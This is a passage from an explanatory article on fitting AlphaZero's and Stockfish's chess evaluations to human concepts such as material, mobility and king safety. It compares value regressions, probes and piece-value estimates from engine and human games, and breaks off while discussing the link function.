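# Regressing game-engine evaluations onto human concepts such as material and mobility

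## Engine values, human concepts and the model that links them

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Most engines combine a search, which plays out possible continuations, with an evaluation, which assigns a number to each position the search reaches. A high number means good prospects for one of the players. For decades, programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, using concepts any club player would recognise, such as the number of pieces, how freely they can move and how well the king is sheltered. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, instead learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Its evaluation comes from a large neural network, which outputs a number without an explanation.

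One way to study an engine's evaluation is to regress it onto human concepts. An analyst collects many positions, records the engine's value for each, computes quantities such as the difference in pawns or a score for king safety, and fits a simple formula that predicts the value from them. The coefficients show how the engine's value tends to vary with each quantity. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) applied this method, which they call value regression, to copies of the AlphaZero network saved at many points in its training.

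### Handcrafted and learned evaluations

The best-known handcrafted evaluation belongs to Stockfish, an open-source engine. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced AlphaZero, used Stockfish 8 as the opponent and described its evaluation as a weighted sum:

v(s, w) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

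Here s is the position, each φ is a feature that a programmer wrote, and each w is that feature's weight, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Most terms compare the two players. A University of Vermont course page reproduces Stockfish's middlegame evaluation as a few lines of code, and nearly every line subtracts one side's value from the other's for a feature such as mobility, threats, passed pawns, space or the king. Engines usually report the result in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

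The sum is accurate only in "quiet" positions, where no capture or check is pending. Stockfish therefore runs a quiescence search, which plays out pending captures, before applying the sum. Its final score for a position comes from a minimax search over many of these sums, which assumes that each player picks their best move.

AlphaZero replaces the sum with a network that has two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

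The input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids, which encode the current position, the seven before it, castling rights and a few counters. In the version that McGrath and colleagues studied, this input passes through 20 residual blocks (layers that each add a correction to the numbers they receive) and then into two heads. The policy head outputs p, a probability for every move. The value head outputs v, a number between −1 and 1. Its last step applies tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into that range.

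Each game that AlphaZero plays against itself in training ends in a result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and training adjusts the network to make (z − v)² small. The value v therefore estimates the average result from a position for the player to move, which equals the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. A value of 0.5 could mean even chances of a win and a draw, or three wins for every loss with no draws.

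AlphaZero uses both outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates continuations from the current position, 800 per move during training, and at each step favours moves with few visits so far, a high probability under p and a high average v in the positions that follow. Its search averages the values of the positions it reaches, whereas Stockfish's uses minimax. Silver and colleagues counted 80 thousand positions a second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish.

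The two evaluations also do somewhat different jobs. McGrath and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's network has to encode a little look-ahead, because a simulation can stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's sum doesn't have to do this, since other code resolves the exchange first. For people studying evaluations, though, the most important difference is form. Anyone can read the weight of a rook or a passed pawn in Stockfish 8's source code, whereas AlphaZero's value is a non-linear function of the board, computed by a network with no separate term for the rook.

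Stockfish has since also replaced its handcrafted, or classical, evaluation with a neural one. Its developers added the neural evaluation beside the classical one in August 2020, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced, and removed the classical code in version 16.1, according to Stockfish's release notes. In their message on the change, NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers explained that the classical evaluation was probably the best of its class, but it made up about a quarter of the code and no longer mattered for playing strength. The classical evaluation remains useful for interpretation because it provides ready-made code for computing chess concepts.

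### Concepts as functions of the position

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function, specified in advance by a person, that takes the network's input and returns a number. Their simplest example is the bishop pair:

c(s) = 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

A concept's definition is more precise than its name. If both players have their two bishops, this function returns 1. A function that subtracted the opponent's bishop pair would be a different concept and would return 0 for the same position.

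Mobility takes more work to define. The source code of Stockfish 12 first marks out a "mobility area" for each player, which excludes squares guarded by enemy pawns or occupied by the player's own king, queen or blocked pawns. It then counts how many squares in that area each knight, bishop, rook and queen attacks, and looks up a bonus for the count. In the middlegame, a knight gets −62 in the engine's internal units if it attacks no squares in the area and +33 if it attacks the full eight. The mobility concept is the difference between the two players' total bonuses. Stockfish 8 uses the same scheme with different numbers. Counting legal moves would also measure mobility, but a regression could well give that measure a different weight.

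Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, use "concept" differently, for a unit of knowledge that a direction in the network's internal space can represent, and they look for concepts that human players do not yet know. In value regression, a person always supplies the concept before anyone examines the network.

McGrath and colleagues took the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation as concepts and added 116 functions of their own. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the longer preprint of the same work, describes each Stockfish term. These are the main ones:

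| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | The value of each piece, adjusted for the square it stands on |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight |
| Mobility | The number of useful squares that each piece attacks |
| King safety | The pawn shelter around the king, and the enemy pieces that attack squares near it |
| Threats | Attacks on weak pieces, such as undefended ones or those that a cheaper piece attacks |
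| Space | Safe squares for a player's pieces on the central files of that player's own half |
| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, with a larger bonus nearer to promotion |

Stockfish 8 also has separate terms for pawn structure and for each type of piece, and a total.

Most terms have two scores, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, because the same feature can matter more at one stage than at the other. In *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, the developer Sobczyk (2021) gives a sample printout from a later version for a position where White is one pawn down and the players' other pieces match. The material term is −0.73 pawns on the middlegame scale and −1.55 on the endgame scale. The endgame deficit is larger than one pawn because the term also reflects where the pieces stand. Rook mobility scores also differ by stage in Stockfish 12, where a rook that attacks fourteen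 squares of the mobility area gets 62 units in the middlegame and 172 in the endgame.

To get one number out of two, Stockfish measures how much material other than pawns is left on the board and blends the scores accordingly:

phase-weighted score = m × middlegame score + (1 − m) × endgame score

The share m is 1 when the board is nearly full and falls to 0 as the pieces come off. If m were 0.5 for the sample position, its material term would be 0.5 × (−0.73) + 0.5 × (−1.55) = −1.14 pawns. The Chess Programming Wiki lists this technique as tapered evaluation. Each term supplies three possible concepts: a middlegame score, an endgame score and a phase-weighted score. McGrath and colleagues used the phase-weighted scores in their value regression.

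### The value regression

With the concepts defined, the model that links them to the engine's value is short:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

The vector c holds the concept values for one position, and w holds a weight for each concept. The product w·c is the weighted sum of the concept values, b is a constant, and v̂ is the predicted value. McGrath and colleagues chose tanh because the network's value head also ends in tanh, which keeps its output between −1 and 1.

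They fitted this model with two lists of concepts. The first has five entries: the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens between the player to move and the opponent. The second has six Stockfish terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. For each list, they fitted the weights to bring v̂ as close as possible to the network's v over 100,000 training positions, with a separate fit for each saved copy of the network.

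A small example shows the arithmetic. All the weights in it are invented. Suppose that a model has three concepts: the difference in pawns with weight 0.30, mobility with weight 0.20 and king safety with weight 0.25, the last two in standard deviations. The constant b is 0.05. The player to move is one pawn up, has a mobility advantage of 1.5 standard deviations and has the less safe king, by 0.8 standard deviations. Then

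w·c + b = 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−0.8) + 0.05 = 0.45

v̂ = tanh(0.45) ≈ 0.42

If the value head outputs 0.50 for this position, the prediction is 0.08 too low. That difference is the residual.

The model applies the weights before the curve, so a pawn with a weight of 0.30 adds 0.30 to the sum, but its effect on the prediction depends on the rest of the sum. In the example, a second extra pawn would raise the sum to 0.75 and the prediction to about 0.64, a gain of 0.21. If the player's sum were already 1.5, the same pawn would raise the prediction only from 0.91 to 0.95. This is appropriate for an estimate of the result, since an extra pawn changes little in a game that is nearly won.

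A single weight also means little without its unit. If the analyst measured mobility in hundredths of a standard deviation, its weight would shrink a hundredfold and every prediction would stay the same. McGrath and colleagues divide the piece weights by the weight of the pawn, so that a rook's value, for example, is given in pawns. The six Stockfish terms have no common unit, so they divide each term by its standard deviation before the fit, and the weights then compare the effects of typical variations in each.

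### Probes run in the other direction

Most of the paper by McGrath and colleagues concerns a different kind of regression, the probe. A probe predicts a concept from the network's activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces for a given position. For a concept with continuous values, such as mobility, the formula is

ĉ = w·z + b

where z holds the activations of one layer. For a yes-or-no concept such as the bishop pair, a logistic curve turns the sum into a probability. McGrath and colleagues fitted a new probe for every concept, every layer and every saved copy of the network. An accurate probe means that a linear formula can recover the concept from that layer. It leaves open whether the value head makes any use of the information, and for that reason the paper turns to value regression as well. Imbalance is a case where the two come apart: probes recover it from early layers,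 yet its weight in the fully trained network's value regression is close to zero.

The two models also differ greatly in size. A probe has a weight for each of the 16,384 activations in one layer of the network, 256 for each square of the board. With 100,000 training positions or fewer, so many weights could fit noise in the sample. McGrath and colleagues therefore add to the probe's squared error a lasso penalty, λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …), that pushes many weights to exactly zero. They choose λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, by testing candidate values on data not used for fitting. A model with many zero weights is called sparse, and in this work only the probes are sparse. The value regression has five or six concepts, and its formula has no penalty in either the preprint or the 2022 journal article.

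Both procedures use the label "L1", which can hide this difference. The L1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values. The probes are trained with a penalty on the L1 norm of their weights, which produces sparsity. The value regression instead minimizes the L1 norm of its errors v̂ − v, one for each position. This brings the predictions close to the engine's values but does not tend to remove concepts from the model. If material, mobility and space each improve the prediction a little, they can all keep nonzero weights.

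A fitted value regression shows which of the chosen concepts, and in what proportions, best predict the engine's evaluation over the chosen positions. The result depends on both the concepts and the positions. If a model contains only piece counts, their weights will also include the value of whatever tends to accompany the pieces, such as some of the mobility that an extra rook brings. The weights also don't identify the mechanism inside the network, which might compute something close to Stockfish's material score or some other quantity that rises and falls with material in ordinary games. McGrath and colleagues accept this limit and describe concept-based methods such as theirs as evidence of correlation, not causation.

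## Choosing what to predict: network output, search value or game result

A value regression has the same formula wherever the predicted number comes from. McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output v. An analyst could instead predict the value a search returns, usually written q, or the result z of the game in which the position occurred.

These numbers can differ greatly for the same position. Suppose White's knight has just captured a black knight, leaving White a knight ahead, and Black can recapture at once. The value head rates the position as it stands, and its output may only partly reflect the coming recapture. A search plays out the recapture and returns a value close to level. The game result depends on everything both players do afterwards, including a blunder thirty moves later.

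| Target | Question it answers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Network output, v | How does the network rate this position before any search? | The network |
| Search value, q | How does the engine rate it after examining continuations? | The network or other evaluation, the search method and the search time |
| Game result, z | How do games from such positions end? | The players and the conditions they play under |

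*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* uses the network output because the aim was to capture the "intuitive" side of chess play, not the truth about each position. This is the most direct choice for studying what a network has learned, since the number comes from the network alone.

### Search values and their units

In AlphaZero, q is the average of the values the simulations return. It stays close to v after a few simulations but can move far from it after thousands, so anyone who runs a regression on q has to state the size of the search. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018) describes how developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, have considered training the value head on q instead of z. A network trained that way would learn to predict the search value, so its v would no longer be a direct estimate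 of the game result.

Stockfish's search scores bring a further difficulty, because their unit has changed. A score of 1.0 once meant an advantage of about one pawn. According to the FAQ of Stockfish, it now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong copy of the engine at a particular time control, and a score of 0.0 means an almost certain draw. Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023), in *On The Value of Chess Squares*, who trained neural networks to predict Stockfish's evaluation from a piece and its square, converted scores to winning chances with a different formula:

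w = 1 / (1 + 10^(−c/4))

Here c is the score in pawns. A score of 1.0 gives w = 0.64. On Stockfish's scale, the same score corresponds to an average of 0.75 points per game if the engine draws every game it does not win. The scale also affects piece values. *PAWN* (2026) values a piece by removing it and recording the change in Stockfish's evaluation, and it puts the queen at only 5.14 pawns, possibly because of this scale.

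*Using least squares to estimate the value of the pieces*, a hobbyist's post on the chess server Lichess, fits a simple regression to search values. It uses positions with unequal material and a stored engine evaluation, leaves out those where a capture had just happened, and fits a plain weighted sum of piece differences with no tanh or other curve. With the pawn set to 1, the knight is worth 2.4, the bishop 2.7, the rook 3.9 and the queen 6.8. The hobbyist put little trust in these numbers, and an earlier fit to a smaller sample had given quite different ones.

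The pawn's own weight was 2.39 pawns of engine evaluation, probably because it includes other advantages that tend to come with an extra pawn. The regression can also undervalue larger pieces such as the rook, because players usually give up a rook for a knight only when they get something in return, as one commenter in the discussion pointed out.

### Piece values from AlphaZero's games

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used game results to estimate piece values in classical chess and nine variants. For each set of rules, they trained an AlphaZero network from scratch for a million steps and had it play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. AlphaZero would play nearly the same game every time under fixed conditions, so they chose each of the first 20 plies (moves by one player) at random, with probabilities proportional to the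 number of visits each move received in the search.

Their model has the same form as the value regression on piece counts that McGrath and colleagues later used. Its inputs are a constant and the five differences in piece counts:

d = (1, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens)

The fit, however, minimises the average squared error against the final result:

g(s) = tanh(w·d), with w chosen to make the average of (z − g(s))² as small as possible

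Because AlphaZero's value head has the same final step and the same training criterion, this model is in effect a tiny value head that has access only to the piece counts. Tomašev and colleagues then divided every weight by the pawn's weight, which makes a pawn worth 1 under every set of rules. The other pieces came out as follows:

| Rules | Queen | Rook | Bishop | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
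| Classical | 9.5 | 5.63 | 3.33 | 3.05 |
| No castling | 9.49 | 5.02 | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| No castling for 10 moves | 9.85 | 5.37 | 3.40 | 3.14 |
| Pawn one square | 9.62 | 5.36 | 3.14 | 2.95 |
| Stalemate=win | 8.96 | 4.76 | 3.13 | 2.95 |
| Self-capture | 9.42 | 5.34 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| Pawn-back | 9.39 | 4.67 | 2.85 | 2.65 |
| Semi-torpedo | 8.3 | 4.69 | 2.95 | 2.72 |
| Torpedo | 7.12 | 3.58 | 2.46 | 2.25 |
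| Pawn-sideways | 5.92 | 2.99 | 1.98 | 1.8 |

The values for classical chess are close to the ones beginners learn, usually 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Only the rook's value falls slightly outside the range given by earlier systems, which is 4.5 to 5.5. Tomašev and colleagues took this match as a sign that their values for the variants, which have no traditional values to compare against, are roughly right too. They also warned that AlphaZero's games are less varied than human games and tend to last longer.

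In Torpedo chess, a pawn can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and in Pawn-sideways chess it can also step one square to the side. Both rules lower the value of every piece in the table, partly because each entry is a piece's weight divided by the pawn's. If a rule makes an extra pawn more likely to win the game, the pawn's weight rises and all the ratios fall, even if an extra queen wins as often as before. Pawns do become more dangerous in Torpedo chess. In 28.7% of the fast games, a pawn promoted with one of the new two-square moves.

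If only the pawn's weight had changed, every ratio would have fallen by the same factor. The ratios for the knight, bishop and queen nearly fit this pattern. In Torpedo chess, these pieces keep 74% or 75% of their classical values, which would follow from a pawn weight about a third higher. In Pawn-sideways chess, they keep 59% to 62%. The rook falls further, to 64% in Torpedo and 53% in Pawn-sideways, so it may have become weaker in its own right, but we can't tell from the table because it contains only ratios. The games support the low values in Pawn-sideways chess. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the 2022 journal version of the work, notes that AlphaZero often favours trading a knight or bishop for two pawns there, which would usually be a bad exchange in classical chess.

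Pawn mobility does not explain every difference in the table. Limiting pawns to one square per move should weaken them and raise the other pieces' ratios, but only the queen's rises, and only slightly, from 9.5 to 9.62. Counting stalemate as a win does not change how any piece moves, but it lowers the rook's ratio from 5.63 to 4.76, possibly because an extra pawn wins more endgames when the defender can no longer escape through stalemate. Some of the smaller differences could also be noise, since the values are reported without margins of error.

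The 2020 paper is inconsistent about the sample size, which matters for judging that noise. One sentence describes the training data as "10,000 AlphaZero self-play board positions", but the section it refers to, the introduction to the piece values and the conclusion all describe 10,000 games. According to the journal version, the fit used the fast-play games. The sample is therefore almost certainly positions from 10,000 games for each set of rules. All positions from one game share the same result, so the data contain far more positions than independent outcomes.

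### Piece values from human games

In games between humans, one player is often stronger than the other. The stronger player is more likely to win material and also more likely to win from any given position. Skill is therefore a confounder, and a regression of results on piece counts alone would attribute some of its effect to the pieces. AlphaZero's games against itself avoid this problem.

Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, dealt with this by adding the players' ratings to the model. The data were about four million standard games played on Lichess in 2013 and 2014, with at least five minutes per player and both ratings at 1200 or above. Pav took one random position from each game and fitted a logistic regression:

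log(p / (1 − p)) = b + r × (rating difference) + w·d + t × (side to move)

Here p is White's chance of winning, and d holds White's piece counts minus Black's. To include draws, Pav entered every game twice, with a draw counted as one win and one loss. The constant b measures White's advantage from moving first, and t measures the value of having the move.

Dividing the weights by a constant converts them to rating points. On this scale, an advantage of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A weight of 195 for the knight means an extra knight improves White's chances about as much as a rating lead of 195 points.

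Ratings are noisy measures of skill, and this noise makes a regression underestimate the effect of skill. In a model with ratings but no pieces, the rating coefficient should have been 1 but was 0.853. When the effect of skill is underestimated, some of it can be wrongly attributed to the pieces. To correct for this, Pav used simulation extrapolation (SIMEX), which adds artificial noise of known size to the ratings, refits the model at each noise level, and extrapolates the trend in the weights back to ratings with no noise. Pav estimated that the original noise in a rating difference had a standard deviation of about 58 points.

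The correction made little difference to the piece values. In the model with piece counts, it raised the rating coefficient from 0.80 to 0.94 but lowered the pawn only from 69.3 to 67.6 points and the queen from 652 to 650. The corrected values for the other pieces were 195 for the knight, 214 for the bishop and 311 for the rook. The knight is therefore worth 2.9 pawns, the bishop 3.2, the rook 4.6 and the queen 9.6.

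These figures come from about three million positions where the next move was not a capture. Before Pav removed the positions where it was, the knight was worth only 147 points and the queen 479, because in many positions one side was about to recapture and the material lead was temporary. Removing them changed the weights much more than the noise correction did. It also moved the weights far outside their 95% confidence intervals, so Pav considered those intervals somewhat misleading.

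Dividing piece values by the value of a pawn hides differences in how much material matters overall, as Pav's results for Atomic chess show. In this variant, every capture sets off an explosion that removes nearby pieces, and material as a whole matters far less than in standard chess. In models that include terms for passed pawns, a queen is worth 658 rating points in standard chess and only 222 in Atomic chess, but the ratios to an ordinary pawn are much closer, at 11.7 and 10.2. The ratios also depend on the other concepts in the model. Adding the passed-pawn terms raised the standard queen from 9.6 pawns to 11.7, mainly because some of the ordinary pawn's weight shifted to those terms.

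### Piece values from Fairy-Stockfish's games

When an engine plays against itself, both sides have the same skill, so no correction for skill is needed. In *Finding the value of pieces*, a 2022 post on Lichess, the blogger Ubdip generated games with Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that plays many chess variants. Ubdip fitted a logistic regression to 100,000 positions, using the differences in piece counts and a term for the side to move. Ubdip excluded positions where the last move was a capture or a promotion, since the material balance might change back. Relative to a pawn, the queen was worth 9.82, the rook 4.93, the bishop 3.28 and the knight 3.16.

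The king's weight was zero. Losing the king would end the game, but both players always have one, so a regression cannot learn anything from the difference in king counts. Having the move was worth only 0.01 pawns. Ubdip explained in a follow-up, *Comments on piece values*, that this number measures how much the side to move helps to predict the result once the model has the material. Knowing whose turn it is helps very little because the turn changes with every ply while the material often stays the same.

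In the follow-up, a sample of another 100,000 positions gave the rook a value of 4.01 pawns when at least 17 pieces were on the board. The same figure was 4.57 in a larger sample that included games with an unorthodox extra piece type. Differences of half a pawn between two such studies may therefore mean little.

### Logistic and tanh models

Tomašev and colleagues used tanh, while Pav and Ubdip used the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), which runs from 0 to 1. The two curves have the same shape. Multiplying the top and bottom of σ(2x) by e^x gives

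σ(2x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)) = e^x / (e^x + e^(−x)) = (1 + tanh x) / 2

The last expression also converts between the two ways of scoring a game. Adding 1 and halving turns AlphaZero's −1, 0 and 1 into the 0, ½ and 1 used in tournaments. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that a value that counts a draw as half a win is an expected score, not a probability of winning. The engine's networks have predicted wins, draws and losses separately since July 2019, so an analyst must combine the three numbers before fitting either curve.

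If a tanh model predicts tanh(w·d), the logistic model that makes the same predictions is σ(2w·d). Every weight doubles, including the pawn's, and the doubling cancels in the ratios:

2w(queen) / 2w(pawn) = w(queen) / w(pawn)

For example, Pav's pawn is worth 67.6 rating points, which corresponds to a logistic weight of 67.6 × ln(10)/400 ≈ 0.389 and a tanh weight of half that, about 0.195. With everything else level, the logistic model gives a player who is one pawn ahead an expected score of σ(0.389) ≈ 0.596. The tanh model gives a value of about 0.192, which converts to the same expected score, (1 + 0.192)/2 ≈ 0.596.

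Two fits to the same data can still differ slightly because the usual logistic regression maximises the likelihood of the results, whereas Tomašev and colleagues minimised squared error. These criteria penalise large errors differently, so they can give somewhat different weights when no set of weights fits perfectly. The choice of curve does not add to this difference.

### Why the targets agree

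The ratios from the different studies can therefore go side by side:

| Source | Target | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Results of AlphaZero's games | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Pav | Results of human games | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| *Finding the value of pieces* | Results of Fairy-Stockfish's games | 3.16 | 3.28 | 4.93 | 9.82 |
| *Using least squares to estimate the value of the pieces* | Search values | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 |

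The three regressions on results agree closely, except on the rook, even though the players have little in common. If the piece weights that McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero's value head came close to the same ratios, that alone would not show that the network counts pieces much as a human does.

The way AlphaZero trains gives a simpler reason to expect agreement. As Silver and colleagues describe, training pushes v towards the expected result from each position, E[z|s]. For any model g that uses only the position, the average squared error against the results splits into two parts:

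average of (z − g)² = average of (z − E[z|s])² + average of (E[z|s] − g)²

The first part is the randomness that remains in the result once the position is fixed. g does not affect it, so minimising the whole is the same as minimising the second part. If v equalled E[z|s], then with enough data a squared-error regression on v would give the same weights as a regression on z over the same positions. This would hold however v was computed, even if it were looked up in a table of the average result for every position, without counting any pieces.

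In a follow-up, Ubdip replaced Stockfish's evaluation with random numbers, kept the normal search, and ran the regression on the results of the games. The queen came out at 5.09 pawns, the rook at 3.56, the bishop at 2.18 and the knight at 1.83. The order is correct even though the engine's evaluation contained no piece values, because an extra queen helps to win games under the rules of chess and the results reflect that.

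The low ratios in this experiment also show that results depend on how well the players play. The same is true of AlphaZero. In the study by Tomašev and colleagues, White scored 54.1% in classical games at the end of training, 51.8% at one second per move and 50.8% at one minute per move. A value head trained under one set of playing conditions therefore may not match results from another.

For a question about the network, v is the right target, and game results are useful mainly as a benchmark. An analyst can fit the same concepts to v and to the game result z over the same positions, using games played under training conditions. If the rook's weight were clearly lower in the fit to v, the network would be underrating positions with an extra rook, compared with how those games ended.

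## Choosing positions and concepts, and fitting the weights

The weights in a value regression depend on which positions the analyst samples, which concepts the model includes, how the concepts are scaled and which loss the fit minimises.

### Sampling the positions

McGrath and colleagues began with 100,000 games drawn at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. They extracted every position, removed duplicates, and randomly sampled 100,000 positions for fitting and 30,000 each for validation and testing. Validation positions help choose settings such as the strength of a penalty, while test positions show how well the finished model predicts.

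Most duplicates come from the opening, where thousands of games pass through the same positions. Without deduplication, the starting position alone would appear about 100,000 times in the pool. McGrath and colleagues found duplicates by comparing FEN strings, a one-line notation for chess positions. A full FEN string ends with two move counters, so the same board at different move numbers counts as two positions unless the analyst drops the counters.

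They sampled individual positions rather than whole games, so the same game can supply both fitting and test positions. They drew 100,000 fitting positions from 100,000 games, an average of one per game. If all games were equally long, about 63% of the test positions would share a game with at least one fitting position. Neighbouring positions in a game are often nearly identical, so a model can score better on the test set than it would on new games. The risk is small for a value regression with six weights and larger for a probe with thousands. An analyst can avoid it by taking one position from each game, as Pav did, or by keeping all positions from a game in the same set.

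### Filtering by material, evaluation and tactics

To fit the piece values, McGrath and colleagues kept only positions where the players have different numbers of at least one type of piece. If all five differences are zero, the model predicts tanh(b) whatever the piece weights are, so the position helps fit only the constant b. A position with a bishop against a knight passes the filter, since neither player has to be ahead.

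Filtering by the engine's evaluation is riskier. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, fitted a linear model that predicts Stockfish's centipawn score from ten yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material. Half of their 200,000 positions had scores between +125 and +250, and the other half between −250 and −125. This range suited their search for concepts that separate good positions from bad ones, but it can distort weights. Suppose better mobility alone is rarely worth more than 50 centipawns. Positions where mobility is the only difference would then almost never enter the sample, and better mobility would appear mainly alongside other advantages.

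Pav removed positions where the next move was a capture, to keep out those in the middle of an exchange, and this changed the weights a great deal. Also removing positions with a capture one ply later changed them little. The queen's weight rose from 650 to 656 rating points and the knight's from 195 to 199. Pav called the filter crude and noted that players win games partly by capturing material, so the filter also removes some of what the regression is meant to measure.

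Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, describe a more exact filter, which they developed to train a neural evaluation for Chinese chess. They accept a position only if it passes three tests:

- neither king is in check
- the static evaluation, made without search, is within 60 centipawns of the quiescence search's score
- the static evaluation is within 70 centipawns of the full search's score

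The last test catches threats such as a fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once and wins one of them a move later. Tan and Watkinson Medina also want a varied sample, with at least 40% of the scores more than 100 centipawns from zero. They warn that an engine trained only on even positions would give away two rooks and still rate the game as equal. A regression also needs this variety, because it cannot estimate the weight of a rook from positions where both sides always have the same number of rooks.

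The fitted weights also depend on the stage of the game. In Pav's model with passed-pawn terms, an ordinary pawn is worth 22.9 rating points between plies 10 and 19 and 91.9 between plies 90 and 99. The queen's value rises proportionally less, from 379 to 778, so it falls from about 16.6 pawns to 8.5. A regression over all stages gives some average of these values, which depends on how many endgames the sample contains. Buro (1995), in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, found the same dependence in Othello, using logistic regression to set the weights of an evaluation function and the number of discs on the board to measure the stage. If the question concerns one stage, it is simplest to fit that stage separately.

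### Human games or the engine's own games

McGrath and colleagues used positions from a fixed archive, so they could evaluate the same positions with every checkpoint. If each checkpoint had supplied positions from its own games, the sample would have changed along with the network, because an untrained network plays almost at random and its games contain strange imbalances that later games do not. A change in the rook's weight could then have come from the network or from the positions. Concepts such as king safety are also likely to be meaningful in human games, because players developed them there.

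The disadvantage of human positions is that AlphaZero's own games lead to different ones. Schut and colleagues passed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmaster games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned in several late layers. AlphaZero's games spanned more directions in the last layer before the heads and in the policy layer, but fewer in the input. Human positions may therefore miss part of what the network represents. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) also found that engines leave more conflicts between pieces unresolved than human players do.

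Positions from human games are better for comparing checkpoints or studying how a network rates the chess that people play, while the engine's own games are better for studying how it rates the positions that usually arise in its play. Tomašev and colleagues estimated piece values from AlphaZero's games. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) ran regressions on Stockfish's neural evaluation, using 100,000 positions sampled from a dataset that Leela Chess Zero had generated.

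Even a large archive of human games contains mostly positions that grew out of familiar openings. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested a network on positions that don't come from these openings, using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. The network has 270 million parameters and plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. The researchers trained probes, rather than a value regression, to recognise six concepts in positions from a standard test suite, then applied the probes to 240 Chess960 positions that experts had annotated, 40 for each concept.

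Accuracy fell for all six concepts under all three probing methods. The largest drop was for knight outposts, from 79.6% to 67.9% with logistic regression, and the smallest was for centre control, from 70.6% to 69.2% with the same method. The drop averaged 7.6 percentage points over the 18 comparisons. Lomasov and colleagues describe it as 10–20%, which is more than most of their figures show. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. That is possible, but the two sets of positions also had different annotators, and the probes may have picked up features peculiar to the first set.

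Piece values seem to carry over better. In human Chess960 games, Pav found that a knight was worth 2.7 pawns, a bishop 3.0, a rook 4.2 and a queen 8.7, all within 10% of the values for standard chess. These figures come from game results, so they do not show how a network would rate the same positions. An analyst can test whether a network's piece values also carry over by fitting the value regression separately to standard and Chess960 positions, if the network accepts Chess960 positions as input.

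### Defining and scaling the concepts

The concepts must be scored from the same player's point of view as the target. AlphaZero's value is for the player to move, whereas many chess programs report scores for White. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which uses the Stockfish 8 terms to study another chess network, relabels White's and Black's scores as "mine" and "opponent" according to whose turn it is. For terms that already combine both players, such as material, it reverses the sign when Black is to move. Without this reversal, a high material score would go with high values on White's turns and low values on Black's, and the fitted weight could be near zero.

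Concepts should also not repeat one another. For example, a model should not include both Stockfish's total score and the terms that make it up. When Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a model with piece counts and simple features such as the bishop pair, they left out Stockfish's material and imbalance terms, which measure much the same things. Press and Golubev automated the check for overlap. They took the winning positions where a new concept held and computed how often an existing concept also held in them. If the overlap was above 70%, they kept only the concept that better separated winning from losing positions.

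McGrath and colleagues divided each of their six Stockfish terms by its standard deviation, which has a simple effect on the weights of an unpenalised model:

standardised weight = raw weight × standard deviation of the concept

Suppose material has a raw weight of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 2 pawns, and mobility has a raw weight of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.4 pawns. Multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives standardised weights of 0.40 for material and 0.20 for mobility. One pawn of mobility score adds more to the prediction than one pawn of material, but a typical difference in mobility adds only half as much as a typical difference in material.

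A standardised weight depends on the sample of positions. If a second sample had more lopsided games, material would have a larger standard deviation and therefore a larger standardised weight, even if the engine rated every position as before. To compare samples, an analyst should use the same set of standard deviations for all of them. Comparisons between checkpoints avoid this problem when every checkpoint evaluates the same positions.

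Piece counts need no scaling because they already share a unit, one piece. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its piece difference would also distort the ratios between the weights. Players seldom differ in their number of queens, so the queen difference has a small standard deviation, and the queen's weight would shrink relative to the pawn's.

### The link function

Suppose that a network gives an average value of 0.20 to positions with an extra pawn and 0.95 to positions with an extra queen, with everything else level. Dividing one by the other makes the queen worth fewer than five pawns:

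0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75

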